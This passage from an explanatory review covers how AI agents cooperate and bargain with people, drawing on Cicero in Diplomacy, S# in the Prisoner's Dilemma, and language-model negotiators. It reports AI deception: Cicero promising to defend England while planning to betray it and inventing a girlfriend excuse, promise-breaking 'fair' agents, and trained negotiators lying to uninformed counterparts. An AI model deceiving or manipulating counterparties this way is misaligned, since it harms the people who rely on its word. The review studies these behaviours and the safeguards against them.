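People persuaded each other about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. The figures for broken commitments are less reliable, because only about half the cases the software flagged were real and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones.

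Cicero may have persuaded people less partly because they distrusted a machine, and not only because of its messages. Players knew that at least one program was in the game, and they became good at identifying it. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although Cicero seems to have broken fewer commitments. By their own account, about 5% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through tactics, which fits both sets of games.

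### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to, but in *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report cases from its games that don't fit this description. In one, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before making the promise. In another case, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

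Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth, which doesn't require the program to have beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also looks at effects, and classes Cicero as deceptive even though its developers aimed for honesty and excluded deceptive messages from its training.

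Cicero's design suggests how this could happen. Its messages about the current turn are based on its real plan, but that plan can change with the next message. Its messages about later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year may have little to do with what Cicero will do. The filter that protects its position also removes warnings of an attack and lets friendly messages through. A partner can therefore end up with a false belief even if most of Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them. The girlfriend excuse probably came from imitating how people chat.

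One of Cicero's developers claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. The transcripts contradict this, at least if a betrayal it had already planned counts as intentional. But Park and colleagues picked out striking cases, which don't show how often Cicero misled people. The game's rules allow lying, and Wongkamjan and colleagues' counts suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than human players did.

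### An algorithm that says what it will do

Cicero has to interpret free conversation between seven players. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) presents a simpler approach called S#, an algorithm that plays two-player games repeated over many rounds and chooses its messages from a fixed list.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. S# uses these payoffs to work out several possible deals, such as always cooperating for 3 points each or taking turns betraying each other for an average of 2.5. For each of five deals, S# prepares one strategy that sticks to the deal and another that also punishes a partner who breaks it. It adds two cautious strategies and one that learns the best response to the partner's behaviour.

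The punishment lasts until the partner has fewer points than if it had kept the deal. A partner that betrays S# once gets 5 points that round instead of 3. S# then betrays the partner, who can get at most 1 point a round. After one round of punishment, the partner has 6 points, the same as if it had kept the deal. After two, it has 7 instead of 9, and S# forgives it.

S# chooses among its strategies as follows:

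1. It keeps an aspiration level, the number of points per round it thinks it can get, and sets aside any strategy that could not reach it.
2. If its partner has proposed a deal, it keeps only the strategies that fit the proposal, unless none of them could reach the aspiration level.
3. It follows one of the remaining strategies for a few rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards the points it actually received, then starts again.

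If S# has an aspiration of 3 points a round but gets only 1, and the new result has a weight of 10%, its aspiration falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. It will then consider slightly worse deals.

Each of S#'s strategies has its own messages. S# proposes a deal and warns that it will punish a betrayal. It praises a partner who keeps the deal. If the partner breaks it, S# announces when the punishment starts and when it ends. Because the messages follow from the strategy S# is using, its actions usually match them. S# also gives less weight to proposals from a partner who doesn't act on them.

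In the main experiment, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both. People found S#'s intentions about as clear as another person's, even though it made more threats and gave less praise. These results agree with *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014), a study of 58 people in which S++, the version without messages, earned about as much with human partners as people did.

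Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well if people had kept their promises and not broken off cooperation once it was established. People who broke it off almost always lost points by doing so.

S# works without complex models of opponents or higher-order theory of mind, according to the preprint *Cooperating with Machines* (2017). It makes its own plan easy to understand and leaves much of the inference to the person. This approach works when a game has a few recognisable deals and enough rounds for threats to matter. Diplomacy has far more possible deals, and a betrayed player may not survive long enough to retaliate.

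### When people know their partner is a machine

The volunteers who played with S# didn't know whether their partner was a person. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether knowing makes a difference. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or with S++. About half of each group were told they had the other kind of partner.

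People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with a person. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a program, whether or not it was. The difference was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second and lasted for the rest of the game. S++ therefore did better than a human partner only when people thought it was human. Another 190 people knew they were playing with a program and read beforehand that they would do better by treating it like a person, but this advice had almost no effect.

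Newer agents that can hold a conversation have narrowed the gap. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner every round and an exchange of messages before each choice. Some played with people and others with language-model agents that had been instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents were told to balance both players' interests, with a slight preference for their own. The researchers told only some participants which kind of partner they had, but the main results were the same either way.

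Even when people knew whether their partner was a person or an agent, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative agents, which always kept their promises. Some participants seem to have returned the cooperative agents' generosity, while others took advantage of it. The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then didn't, and people cooperated most with agents that did this occasionally. This doesn't show that broken promises increase cooperation, because the three types of agent also differed in other ways, including how they talked, and a person who met a new agent each round could not punish the one that had cheated them.

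A machine can also get a worse deal when people know it is a machine, even if it behaves exactly like a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put people into groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. On-screen labels identified some players as AI, but all 2,234 participants were human.

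| In groups with both labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms rather than because they were excluded. The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds. It was almost the same in groups told that the AI was acting for a person, at £0.148 a round instead of £0.160. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain may get a worse deal because of the other side's attitude to machines, though the study used only labels and no real agents.

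### Language models at the bargaining table

Language models also bargain differently from people. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a price negotiation in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the midpoint of the range acceptable to both sides was about $230,000. Human buyers and sellers opened near the midpoint and settled there. Every language-model buyer opened at exactly $225,000, and some language-model sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early despite instructions not to. People's most common approach, used 30% of the time, was to listen and ask questions. The models, which were small versions of GPT-4.1 and similar systems, each did this less than 5% of the time.

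Final totals can hide differences in how people and AI bargain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculate probabilities explicitly in the same trading game. Groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total value, but the models made cautious proposals and accepted most offers, while people pressed for more and had more offers refused. If a cautious agent bargained with a pushy person, the total might stay the same while the agent's owner got a smaller share. The study compared separate groups, so it didn't test this.

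Language-model agents haven't reliably gotten better deals when told what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents this information in negotiations over several issues. The agents represented the other side's preferences accurately in their reasoning, but they often gave it what it valued without asking for something they themselves wanted in return. The opening offers largely determined the result. GPT-4 had a similar problem in the football-and-ballet game, where it predicted its partner's choice but failed to use the prediction.

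People can improve how an agent bargains by the instructions they give it. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) summarises a competition in which participants wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, and more dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share for themselves. Vaccaro and Curhan say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person, so a prompt that works well between agents may not work on a human seller.

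Companies already use such agents with real counterparties. Wang and colleagues mention that Pactum's AI agents negotiate with human vendors on behalf of Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. People will therefore complete a negotiation with a machine, but the speed of these deals doesn't show who got the better terms. Pactum's agents also work for a large buyer with a lot of bargaining power. A personal agent that shops for one customer would have much less, and the experiments with labelled players suggest that people might also treat it less favourably. None of the bargaining experiments described here followed personal agents making real purchases for their owners.

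### Better deals and better manipulation

An agent that can tell what a person wants can find deals that help both sides. Suppose a buyer would pay £50 extra for early delivery, which costs the seller £10. If the seller's agent works this out and cooperates by offering early delivery for £30, each side gains £20. But the agent could also use the same knowledge to bargain hard, charging £49 and keeping £39 of the £40 gain for the seller. If it falsely claimed that early delivery cost the seller £45, the buyer might think the price was generous, and the agent would be manipulating them.

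The agent needs the same inference in all three cases, so better theory of mind doesn't by itself make it a better partner. How it uses what it learns depends on its goal and the limits on its behaviour. For example, Cicero proposes whichever of its partner's likely moves would help Cicero most. These proposals are useful to the partner when their interests coincide, but can lure the partner into a bad move when they don't.

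*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that when language model agents negotiated, those with private information were systematically dishonest towards those without it. The uninformed agents were somewhat credulous, but the lies did not get the informed agents better deals. Training agents to get better deals made them stronger negotiators but less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, the seller became aggressive and took most of the benefit, and their combined gain was smaller than that of untrained agents. These negotiations were between programs, so they don't show how good trained agents would be at deceiving people. But the results suggest that rewarding an agent only for its own deals is a bad way to make it honest.

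One safeguard is to tie what an agent says to what it plans to do. S# usually does what it says it will do because its messages and moves come from the same strategy. Cicero is weaker evidence for this approach because its plans could change after it sent a message, and its filter favoured messages that helped its own position. An agent built this way would also need to treat an earlier promise as a reason not to change its plan. Cicero gives some weight to staying consistent with its conversations, but a large enough gain outweighs it.

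Software could also warn people about suspicious offers. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's own estimates of the value of positions to flag proposals in Diplomacy that are likely to be deceptive. Such warnings could help because people are poor at spotting lies. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, human players identified only five of the 45 lies they told each other. But the method needs a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to both sides, which is much easier to get in a board game than in a private sale. Park and colleagues also recommend tests of whether a model's statements are consistent, and tools that look for signs of lying in its internal activity.

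Park and colleagues want laws that require AI systems to identify themselves, along with strict risk assessments for systems capable of deception. Disclosure lets people be on their guard, and the players who knew about Cicero were more suspicious. However, they doubted its messages more often than those of people who broke more promises. Disclosure also has the drawbacks that the bargaining and cooperation experiments measured. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) suggest that people might agree to a general policy of letting machines hide what they are, in return for better cooperation. The results with fair agents weaken the case for this, because those agents did not hide what they were and still got as much cooperation as people did.
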